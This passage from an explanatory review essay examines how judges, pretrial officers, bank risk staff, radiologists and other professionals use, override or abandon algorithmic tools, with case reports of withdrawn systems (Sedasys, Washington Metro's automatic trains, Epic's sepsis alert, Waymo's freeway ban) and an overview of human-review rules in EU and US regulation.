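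This advice was of little use to the judges. They already had habits about when to order reports, and nearly half of them found the reports unhelpful. In many counties, a report contained only what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. It could also take 60 days or more, which might keep someone charged with a minor offence in jail longer. Other judges barely knew the tool existed. One did not believe that the county used it and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

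Pruss argues that these organisational problems explain the judges' behaviour better than distrust of algorithms or fear of being replaced. Even keen supporters of risk assessment ignored this tool, and one self-described "cheerleader" preferred a more detailed one that the county already had. The judges also showed some professional pride, and seven thought their own sentencing was better than their colleagues'.

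Only 15 of the 86 judges whom Pruss approached took part, and Pruss had campaigned against such technology. But judges who agree to discuss a risk tool probably know more about it than most, so the sample may well overstate how much judges use it. Pruss calls the judges' behaviour algorithm aversion. That label is doubtful under the usual definition, because nobody had shown that following the tool led to better sentences. An outside audit tested the tool's accuracy but assumed that judges would follow its recommendations.

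Angèle Christin, who studies communication at Stanford, found a similar gap between official and actual use in both journalism and criminal justice. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, then began gathering information on three American criminal courts and one French one. Editorial managers had installed software on every employee's computer to track how many people read each article, but some writers never opened it. Many judges and prosecutors also did not use the risk scores their courts had adopted.

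Some of this resistance was about power. Pruss reports that in earlier research by Christin and the sociologist Sarah Brayne, legal professionals and police officers resisted most strongly, by stalling or by spoiling the data, when managers could also use a system to monitor them. Pennsylvania's tool was not also meant for monitoring judges, which may be why they were more bored than hostile.

Journalists' reactions also depended on what they thought audience figures were for. LSE's *Book Review* (2021), on Christin's later book *Metrics at Work*, describes one newsroom where managers used the figures to measure commercial success. Journalists there kept their distance from the figures because they didn't consider commercial success part of their job. In a French newsroom, journalists were more ambivalent because they also took the figures as a sign that their work mattered to the public.

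### Citing the score when it helps

Judges can also refer to a score in public and decide privately when to give it weight. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who decided on pretrial release in four large American courts, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The same judge would often welcome risk scores in some cases and dismiss them in others, though Esthappan had expected each judge to do only one or the other.

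Judges who doubted the scores still relied on them when they had no time to read the file. One said a score was most useful when he had just rushed into court. Another paid attention only to very high or very low scores.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. She also distrusted some low scores, since the tool did not account for weapons or victims. Esthappan later saw her interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score. The client was accused of battery involving a gun with an extended magazine, and Garcia ordered him detained.

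Most hearings that Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. Judges who wanted to depart from a score would say "despite" the score and briefly give a reason. One admitted to sometimes using a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Court records don't show whether a score persuaded the judge or justified a decision the judge had already made. The judges worried about releasing someone who went on to hurt people and about ending up in the newspaper, but they faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested. In McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, this kind of lopsided blame makes caution the safe personal choice.

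Esthappan's interviews don't show whether the judges' exceptions were right. Garcia had a fact that the tool lacked, but nobody tested whether defendants with extended magazines are more likely to be rearrested than others with the same score.

### Changing what goes in

Someone may adjust a defendant's risk score before it reaches the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of the interviews were in Virginia, where pretrial officers question defendants in jail, enter the answers into a risk tool and send the court a recommendation.

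Virginia asks its officers to override no more than 15% of the tool's recommendations and to explain each override in writing. An officer near that limit can leave the recommendation alone and write a note about "aggravating" circumstances, which may have the same effect on the judge. He can also change the inputs. One officer said that when a defendant was close to the cutoff, he would "play with" the answers about employment and drug use to see if the recommendation changed, and that he sometimes kept the new answer.

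The scoring rules leave room for discretion. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed. Two people with the same job could therefore get different scores, and the records would show no override in either case. Limiting overrides may partly shift officers' discretion into the scoring, where nobody can count it.

The officers gave Riley different reasons for intervening. One was reluctant to recommend release for homeless people who used heroin every day, because she feared they would die. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests but not overdoses. Another officer opposed bail for anyone charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, so that nobody could blame his agency if the person did it again. He preferred to "let the judge override me". A third agency printed a disclaimer on every report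 that the recommendation was automatic and didn't reflect the opinions of its staff.

### Risk officers and their numbers

Anette Mikes, an accounting scholar, studied how risk models in banks can give authority to the people who run them. *Risk Management and Calculative Cultures* (2009) compares banks whose risk staff trusted their models with banks whose risk staff were more doubtful. Her later *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* draws on two detailed case studies and 53 further interviews with risk staff at five other large banks, carried out between 2001 and 2010.

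She calls such shared attitudes to models *calculative cultures*. "Quantitative enthusiasts" believed that models could capture most of the bank's risks, and wanted to base decisions on the numbers. "Quantitative sceptics" treated the numbers as one input, useful for spotting trends, and relied on experience for the rest.

Each culture gave risk officers a different kind of influence, and *Chief Risk Officers at Crunch Time* describes the two resulting roles. A "strategic controller", which suits enthusiasts, builds risk figures into the way the bank measures performance. A "strategic advisor", which suits sceptics, is an expert whose opinion influences important decisions.

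Suppose a trading desk earns $30 million, and the bank's model estimates that it needs $200 million of capital to cover possible losses. The desk's return on that capital is 15%. If the estimate rises to $300 million, the return drops to 10%, and the desk may miss its target and lose part of its bonus. A controller can restrain the desk in this way without attending any meetings, but she loses this influence if traders can get the estimate lowered. An adviser can warn about a danger that no model includes, but managers who dislike the warning can ignore it more easily than they can ignore the model's estimate.

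Mikes's research shows how risk staff gained influence, but not which culture lost less money. The sceptics' approach depends on having experienced people whom executives will listen to. The enthusiasts' approach depends on preventing the people a model constrains from controlling it, which JPMorgan failed to do in 2012.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies won't repay their debts. Their positions grew so large that rivals nicknamed one trader the "London Whale". The positions lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reconstructs what happened.

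JPMorgan monitored its traders using *value at risk*, or VaR, an estimate of likely trading loss. The bank's version gave the amount that losses should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its own limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved temporarily raising the bank's limit to $140 million.

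Meanwhile, the office had a new VaR model waiting for approval. One of its own London staff had developed it after analysts there concluded that the old model overstated risk. The bank's model reviewers approved it at the end of January, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach without the traders selling anything. They kept buying, and the face value of their positions grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

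JPMorgan's inquiry, published in January 2013, found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, it would have given 10/210, or about 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or about 9.5%. The inquiry concluded that this error probably halved the measured volatility, and that the reviewers may have overlooked the model's flaws because the office was pressing them to hurry. In May 2012 the bank had gone back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

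Replacing a model isn't wrong in itself, since banks need to correct their mistakes. This replacement looks like overruling a warning because the office was over its limit at the time and stood to gain from the change. The office also breached its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In February another measure put its potential loss over a year at $6.3 billion, a figure that a senior risk manager in the office dismissed as "garbage". The subcommittee was too generous in treating that figure as an accurate forecast, because the measure estimated an extreme loss rather than a likely one. But the figure was still a good reason to look harder at the portfolio.

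Counting overrides would not have revealed this, because nobody had to reject the new model's output. The bank had reviewers whose job was to challenge models, and a limit that worked as intended when the traders first crossed it. But the reviewers lacked the standing, or perhaps the will, to make the office wait. They could have required it to run both models side by side and kept the old limit in force until somebody explained why one model's figure was twice the other's.

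### When experts question the machine

Experts may also ignore a system because they can't find out why its results differ from their own judgments. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to look for breast and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age.

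In all three departments, the AI tools' results often contradicted the radiologists' first impressions without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer consistently took these results into account in their final decisions. They investigated disagreements by relating the result to what they knew and could see for themselves. The other two departments had also adopted AI, but it made little difference to their radiologists' conclusions.

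All were radiologists at one hospital, so professional pride alone is unlikely to explain why only one department engaged with its tool. But the tools and tasks differed, and a result is easier to question when there is something on the image to re-examine. Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists used the results, not whether patients got better diagnoses. Engaging with an AI's result doesn't guarantee a good decision, as the mammogram experiment with planted errors showed.

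### Looking less competent

A professional might also avoid AI because colleagues would think less of her for using it. Four experiments with 4,439 people, reported in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), suggest that they would. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did see AI users that way.

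Doctors face the same problem. In *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making* (2025), Haiyang Yang, Tinglong Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional doctor. On a seven-point scale, they rated the doctor's skill at 5.9 when the description didn't mention AI, 5.0 when the doctor used AI to check a decision, and 3.8 when the doctor relied mainly on AI. The lower ratings could be partly reasonable, since a doctor who relies on AI may be less skilled.

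That explanation doesn't work when the quality of the output is fixed. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers review the same code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women (13%) than for men (6%).

For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), David Almog hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a longer contract if an evaluator thought well of them. Workers followed the AI less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their accuracy fell. They feared that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

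Following a machine can protect a person's reputation in one setting and damage it in another. The judges Esthappan studied cited risk scores to deflect criticism, whereas the workers Almog studied hid their reliance on AI. One likely reason is that the courts had officially adopted the scores, so a judge who followed one was following procedure, while an engineer who chooses to use AI doesn't have that protection. The harm to reputation may also shrink as AI use becomes routine.

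### Status, or something the system leaves out

People who resist a system may be protecting their status, or they may be protecting knowledge or duties that the system ignores. Almog's workers fit the first explanation, because the AI's advice was equally good whether or not anyone was watching. The officer who feared that heroin users would die fits the second. Her colleague who wanted the judge to take responsibility for rape cases fits neither very well, since he was avoiding blame rather than defending his expertise or a duty to the defendant.

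Interview answers often fit both explanations. One Pennsylvania judge told Pruss that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". The remark could reflect vanity, or it could fairly describe a legal duty to consider each defendant individually. Interviewees also have a reason to give the more flattering explanation, since few judges would tell a researcher that they ignore a tool because it makes them feel less important.

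Researchers could separate the motives by changing one thing at a time. Almog changed who could see the worker's choices and kept the advice the same. A court could instead change the advice by adding the missing facts to the tool. If Garcia rejects low scores in gun cases because the tool leaves out weapons, she should reject fewer of them once weapons are included. If she mainly dislikes being directed by a tool, she will probably find another objection. Offering a different tool would also help separate the motives. The Pennsylvania judges who ignored the state's tool praised their county's more detailed one, so they were evidently not defending their status against all algorithms.

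Researchers could also compare the outcomes of overrides where the person named a specific missing fact with those where the person gave only a general reason. If only the first kind improved results, that would support the knowledge explanation. Researchers would need to measure the right outcomes, which for the officer who worried about overdoses means counting deaths as well as new arrests.

A person's motive for overriding a tool matters when an organisation decides how to respond, even though it doesn't determine whether the override was right. Staff who fear looking incompetent may use a good tool more if their managers can't see how often they follow it, but that privacy wouldn't help a judge whose tool doesn't consider whether a gun was involved.

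## Case reports of systems that were withdrawn

When an organisation withdraws a system, even the staff who used it well lose access to it, whereas a judge who ignores a risk tool leaves it available to her colleagues. Researchers can't randomly assign hospitals or railways to give up a system, so most of the evidence on why organisations withdraw them comes from case reports.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

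*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn, including chatbots, hiring software, facial recognition and formulas for allocating benefits. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, and the rest were still in use. The paper counts a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it, so the count includes PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, even though it still had contracts with dozens of American cities.

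They define abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. This includes systems not yet in use, but excludes those dropped because they were expensive or unprofitable. The researchers relied on public sources, such as news articles, court documents and databases of AI incidents, and picked cases with enough material to build a timeline. They would therefore miss systems that were dropped quietly, and 24 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often such campaigns succeed. Few organisations explained their decisions in public, and the researchers suspect that some also had financial reasons they didn't mention.

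The campaigns went through up to six phases, sometimes repeating or skipping one. People first learn that an algorithm exists or does harm (*discovery*). Critics then gather evidence (*diagnosis*) and publicise it (*dissemination*). The owner responds (*dialogue*), then repairs, keeps or abandons the algorithm (*decision*). In the last phase (*death*), the owner winds the algorithm down and people may seek redress for past harm.

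A public complaint can lead an organisation to withdraw a system within days. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating-disorder charity, giving advice such as counting calories. An executive of the charity accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation. Two days after the post, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down. Pittsburgh's trial of predictive policing, by contrast, began in February 2017, but residents learned of it only in October 2018, from a research paper. In June 2020 the city said the trial was over.

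Consumer products were withdrawn faster than algorithms that governments used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone chatbots were also easier to abandon than algorithms that other processes depended on. After courts ruled against formulas for allocating home care, for example, officials had to rush to find another way of assessing people. News coverage, outside audits and early public notice sped up withdrawals. Missouri published its plan for a home-care algorithm in advance, which let critics estimate its effects on 1,200 patients. Secrecy slowed campaigns, though critics sometimes got around it, for instance by interviewing women whom Spain's VioGén system had assessed for their risk of further domestic violence.

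Lawsuits were slow and expensive. Litigation took three years to end the use of an Arkansas algorithm that cut disabled people's care hours. In Idaho, lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. New laws banning a type of algorithm took much less time.

These patterns come from reading the cases, and many of the factors occur together. For example, a chatbot is a standalone consumer product, and anyone can test it and post the result. Forty cases can't show which of these features matters most.

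Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm didn't revisit its past decisions, so withdrawal usually did nothing for people already harmed. But British exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had given in 2020 with teachers' assessments, and Idaho restored the care budgets it had cut. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who sued, but hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing.

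Oregon's child-welfare department spent four years piloting a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment, modelled on the one in Allegheny County. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported that such tools could worsen racial disparities, and US senator Ron Wyden asked the department about bias. Two weeks after the story, the department decided to stop using the tool, but it did not reopen closed investigations.

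The timing suggests that publicity was decisive, though officials may already have had doubts. Johnson and colleagues give no figures comparing Oregon screeners' decisions with and without the tool, so the case doesn't show whether the state gave up a working system. Removing a tool also doesn't necessarily reduce disparities. In Allegheny County, screeners investigated a slightly smaller share of Black children after the county introduced its tool than before.

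### A sedation machine that few hospitals bought

The withdrawal of the Sedasys machine falls outside a definition based on harm. Sedasys, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations while monitoring their vital signs. According to Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, it did this with no anaesthesia professional in the room.

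A panel of outside experts recommended in May 2009 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve the Sedasys sedation machine, but the agency rejected it the following year, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported, and Ethicon appealed. The FDA approved the machine in May 2013 for minimal to moderate sedation of adults who were healthy or only mildly ill. Johnson & Johnson said in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) that the machine reduced the risks of oversedation and helped patients recover faster.

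Approval meant that the regulator considered Sedasys safe and effective enough for this use, but not necessarily safer than an anaesthetist. The strongest argument for calling it a working system is cost. According to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016), it could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200.

Few hospitals bought the machine. NCSES's *Case study*, a summary by the US government's science statistics centre, dates the launch to October 2014 and the failure to March 2016. Gizmodo reported that only four hospitals were using it by mid-2015. Most hospitals had never stopped using people to sedate patients, so few had to replace the machine when it was withdrawn.

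The American Society of Anesthesiologists had campaigned against the machine, arguing that it could not match the care of a trained professional. Its members also stood to lose work. Engadget reports that the society backed down once the machine was restricted to routine procedures such as colonoscopies. But the restriction shrank the market, and the government summary lists both the opposition and the narrow range of procedures as causes of the machine's failure.

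There are other explanations for the withdrawal of Sedasys. In May 2015 Ethicon issued a recall because some users had damaged the machine's plastic by cleaning it with unapproved methods, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. The following year, Johnson & Johnson was restructuring its device business, according to Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, and the company said it wanted to invest in products with better growth prospects. Nobody can tell from this one case how well Sedasys would have sold if anaesthetists had welcomed it.

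The company's decision depended on its own profits, which can differ from the benefit to users. A machine might save $1,800 per procedure and still lose money for a maker with only four customers. The saving might also go to insurers rather than to the hospitals that buy the machine.

### Fifteen years of manual driving

Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with trains that could drive themselves. In 2009 a Red Line train hit a stopped train, killing nine people. Metro soon switched to manual driving, which was possible because its trains still carried operators, a fallback that many automated systems lack.

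The accident investigators concluded that automatic driving had not caused the crash, the Washington Examiner's *Metro will return to automated service in December* reports. The fault was in the track circuits, which detect trains through the rails and had failed to show the stopped train, according to WTOP's *Metro to begin transition to self-driving trains in December* (2024).

Switching to manual driving was still a reasonable precaution at first. An automatic train relied on those circuits to know whether the track ahead was clear, whereas a driver could also look out of the window. That reason no longer applied once Metro had fixed the circuits, but the agency kept automatic driving off while it dealt with other safety problems, according to Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024). METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains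 5 years after fatal crash* (2014) describes a plan to let computers drive six Red Line trains a day outside the rush hour, but the full return to automatic driving didn't begin until ten years later.

Manual driving also has risks. Metro's safety regulator, WMSC, counted 42 times since January 2021 that a train or maintenance vehicle had passed a red signal (*Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting*, 2025). In May 2025, five months after automatic driving returned to the Red Line, Metro's chief executive said that no automatic train had done so. That is encouraging but weak evidence. The 42 overruns average about four every five months across all the lines and rail yards, so one line could easily go five months without any.

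Automatic trains made smaller mistakes. WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) reports that they stopped in the wrong place at Red Line stations 30 times in April 2025. Metro's chief executive said this meant 99.99% reliability, which implies about 300,000 stops, and called the errors a reliability issue rather than a safety issue. Metro also cited a 2022 review by others in the industry that found automatic driving safer, and it expected automation to cut nearly five minutes from journeys on one line.

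The regulator agreed on 9 December 2024 that Metro had completed its safety certification, and the Red Line returned to automatic driving six days later. The other lines followed by mid-June 2025, according to Vantuono's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* (2025). Drivers still take over in snow and ice, in rail yards, near work crews and when trains in both directions share a track. WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns presented at December 10 2024 Meeting* (2024) describes manual driving as the safest option in such conditions.

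On this evidence, Metro probably left a working system unused for much of the 15 years. The evidence is thin, partly because while the system was off, Metro could learn little about how automatic trains would have performed.

### An alert that went off too often

Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model alerted staff when the score was high. In April 2020 a University of Michigan hospital switched the alerts off.

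The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter whose co-authors include the committee's chair, explains that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had a fever because of Covid-19, and the model raised false alarms. This is *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use.

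Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that the hospital acted three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, following complaints from nurses about the number of alerts. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

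The nurses were right that alerts had multiplied, but the extra alerts were not necessarily false. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many people with Covid-19 became dangerously ill. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, and that the usual response to a sepsis alert assumes a bacterial infection. The committee could therefore have been right to stop the alerts even if the model was still identifying very sick patients.

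The model was probably not much use before the pandemic either. University of Michigan researchers tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, which would be 50% for guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 76 to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

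For every 1,000 stays, their figures imply roughly the following:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 |
| No alert | 48 | 772 |

The fairest test of the model is whether it catches cases that staff would miss. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that it flagged only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. The hospital thus seems to have withdrawn a poor system because of a sudden change in alerts, a year before anyone published evidence that it performed poorly in normal use.

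Neither account of the decision describes a replacement, so staff presumably went back to spotting sepsis without the alerts. Epic later overhauled the model, changed what it predicted, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUC was 86% when they judged it by each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 62% when they judged every score it produced.

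Nurses have to respond to alerts as they come, so the lower figure may be closer to their experience. One hospital could keep the model based on the first figure, while another could withdraw it based on the second.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of the incident was widely shared. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

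Waymo's overall safety record looked good. In September the company said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. An independent study of some 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

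These averages provide little evidence about freeway safety, because Waymo began taking passengers on freeways only in 2025 and most of its miles were probably on city streets. The cars could also be much safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic but worse at recognising a closed lane. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but a few incidents without harm are weak evidence of safety. Even if one such incident in ten injured somebody, three in a row would pass without injury 73% of the time.

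The department was also responding to a repeated failure. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after its cars entered construction zones, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. It then resumed the service. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the department cited these earlier restrictions and corrections when it explained the ban. The November incidents were evidence that the repair had not worked, and a failed repair is a better reason for withdrawal than a single surprising error.

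California's order applied only within the state. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then chose to pause freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its taxis still ran on city streets, and it continued testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. Unlike Metro, Waymo can therefore keep learning how its system performs on freeways while passengers can't use it there.

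The ban protects construction workers from Waymo's cars, but it could put some passengers at greater risk. If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers holds on freeways, passengers who drive themselves instead are more likely to crash. Whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes depends on freeway crash rates and on how passengers travel instead. By mid-November, the department had set no date for lifting the ban. Waymo must first show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

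### What sets off a withdrawal

These four withdrawals had different triggers, and in most of them it is uncertain whether the system was working.

| System | Was it working? | Immediate trigger | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedasys | On cost, yes; unclear on safety | Poor sales | The maker |
| Metro's automatic trains | Probably, once the circuits were fixed | A fatal crash | The transit agency |
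| Michigan's sepsis alert | Doubtful, even before the pandemic | Nurses' complaints | A hospital committee |
| Waymo on freeways | Fewer crashes overall; unclear on freeways | Repeated entry into construction zones | The state, then Waymo |

None of these organisations withdrew a system after comparing its average results with those of the alternative. Average performance may still matter often, because a company that compares two models and drops the weaker one, or shelves a new model after internal tests, has little reason to announce it. Such withdrawals rarely become case reports. Crashes and viral videos do get reported, so visible failures may seem more important than they are.

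Reacting to a visible failure is sometimes a mistake, as it was for Dietvorst and colleagues' volunteers, who saw ordinary errors from a model that still outperformed them. A track circuit that can't detect a train is different because the same fault could exist elsewhere on the network, and waiting for the average safety record to worsen would mean waiting for more deaths. The right response depends on whether the failure reveals something new about the system and whether the alternative avoids it.

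Fear of blame may also push officials towards withdrawal, as it pushes bail judges towards caution. If a Waymo car killed a construction worker after two warnings, people would ask why California had left the cars on the freeway, but they wouldn't trace a human driver's crash to the ban. Nothing in the public record shows that such fear influenced the department.

Legal risk was most important in the campaigns over public benefits, where the people affected couldn't choose another product. Professional opposition played a clear part only in the Sedasys case, and even there it is hard to separate from weak sales. The Michigan nurses also objected to a system, but they were reporting a change in its behaviour, which the alert counts confirmed. A manager who dismissed every staff complaint as resistance would have missed a useful warning.

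An organisation can withdraw a system from some uses and keep it in others. California let Waymo's cars stay on city streets, where their record was good, and Metro now uses drivers only in conditions where they seem necessary. Partial withdrawal keeps most of the benefit if the fault is confined to one setting, but it would not have helped in Michigan, where the pandemic changed the patient population throughout the hospital.

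The conditions for a system's return also matter. California told Waymo what it had to prove for its system to return. Metro kept automatic train operation switched off for years after investigators had cleared it, perhaps because restarting it required a long safety certification, while manual driving could continue without one.

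## Tests of rules that require human review

Legislators who worry about an automated system can require a person to review its decisions instead of banning the system. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this as the safeguard American policymakers now choose by default. European data-protection law has included such a rule since the 1990s. These rules work only if the reviewer can tell which outputs are wrong.

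### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision themselves.

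The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could pay a clerk to approve every output. European regulators therefore say in their guidance that review must be more than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency that supplied only scores and left the decisions to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Few rulings explain what counts as real review, and the Dutch data-protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, acknowledges this difficulty in its guide *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

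The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

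Article 14 warns overseers about accepting wrong outputs (automation bias) but not about overriding correct ones (algorithm aversion). Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much. When Skitka's team explained it to students, the students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many problems that the aid had failed to announce. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match, but adding a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's experiments.

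Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adopted one the following July. According to the National Law Review, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, evidence on whether such rules work has to come from experiments and older review requirements.

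### What American bank regulators recommend

American bank regulators are more concerned with people who review a model itself than with those, such as loan officers, who review its output for one applicant. In April 2026 three federal agencies issued new guidance, SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It calls for effective challenge throughout a model's life by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get the model changed.

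The guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. If the model no longer performs as expected, the bank may need to adjust it, rebuild it or add an overlay. For example, a bank whose model was built in good times might use an overlay to add two percentage points to every predicted default rate when a recession begins. But the agencies set no limit on how long an overlay can last, and they don't specifically ask banks to check whether it improved the forecasts.

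SR 26-2 replaced the agencies' main guidance on models, SR 11-7 (2011), as well as a 2021 statement on models used to combat money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew a handbook booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance is not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, so it covers a model that predicts defaults but not a chatbot that summarises the applicant's file for the loan officer. The agencies leave banks to decide what controls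 the excluded tools need, and said they planned to ask for information about how banks use AI.

JPMorgan's 2012 losses were an early test of this approach. The 2011 guidance called for effective challenge, but less than ten months later the bank's reviewers approved the faulty risk model that halved the reported risk of its London traders. One failure doesn't show that the guidance was useless, because banks have little reason to announce when their reviewers stop a bad model.

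### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022), the best-known criticism of review requirements, surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

Green observes that these policies let governments use algorithms in serious matters on the understanding that a person will catch the mistakes. He argues that people can't do this reliably, so the policies don't protect the public as intended. People defer to wrong outputs, override correct ones and bring in biases of their own, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning have not solved the problem.

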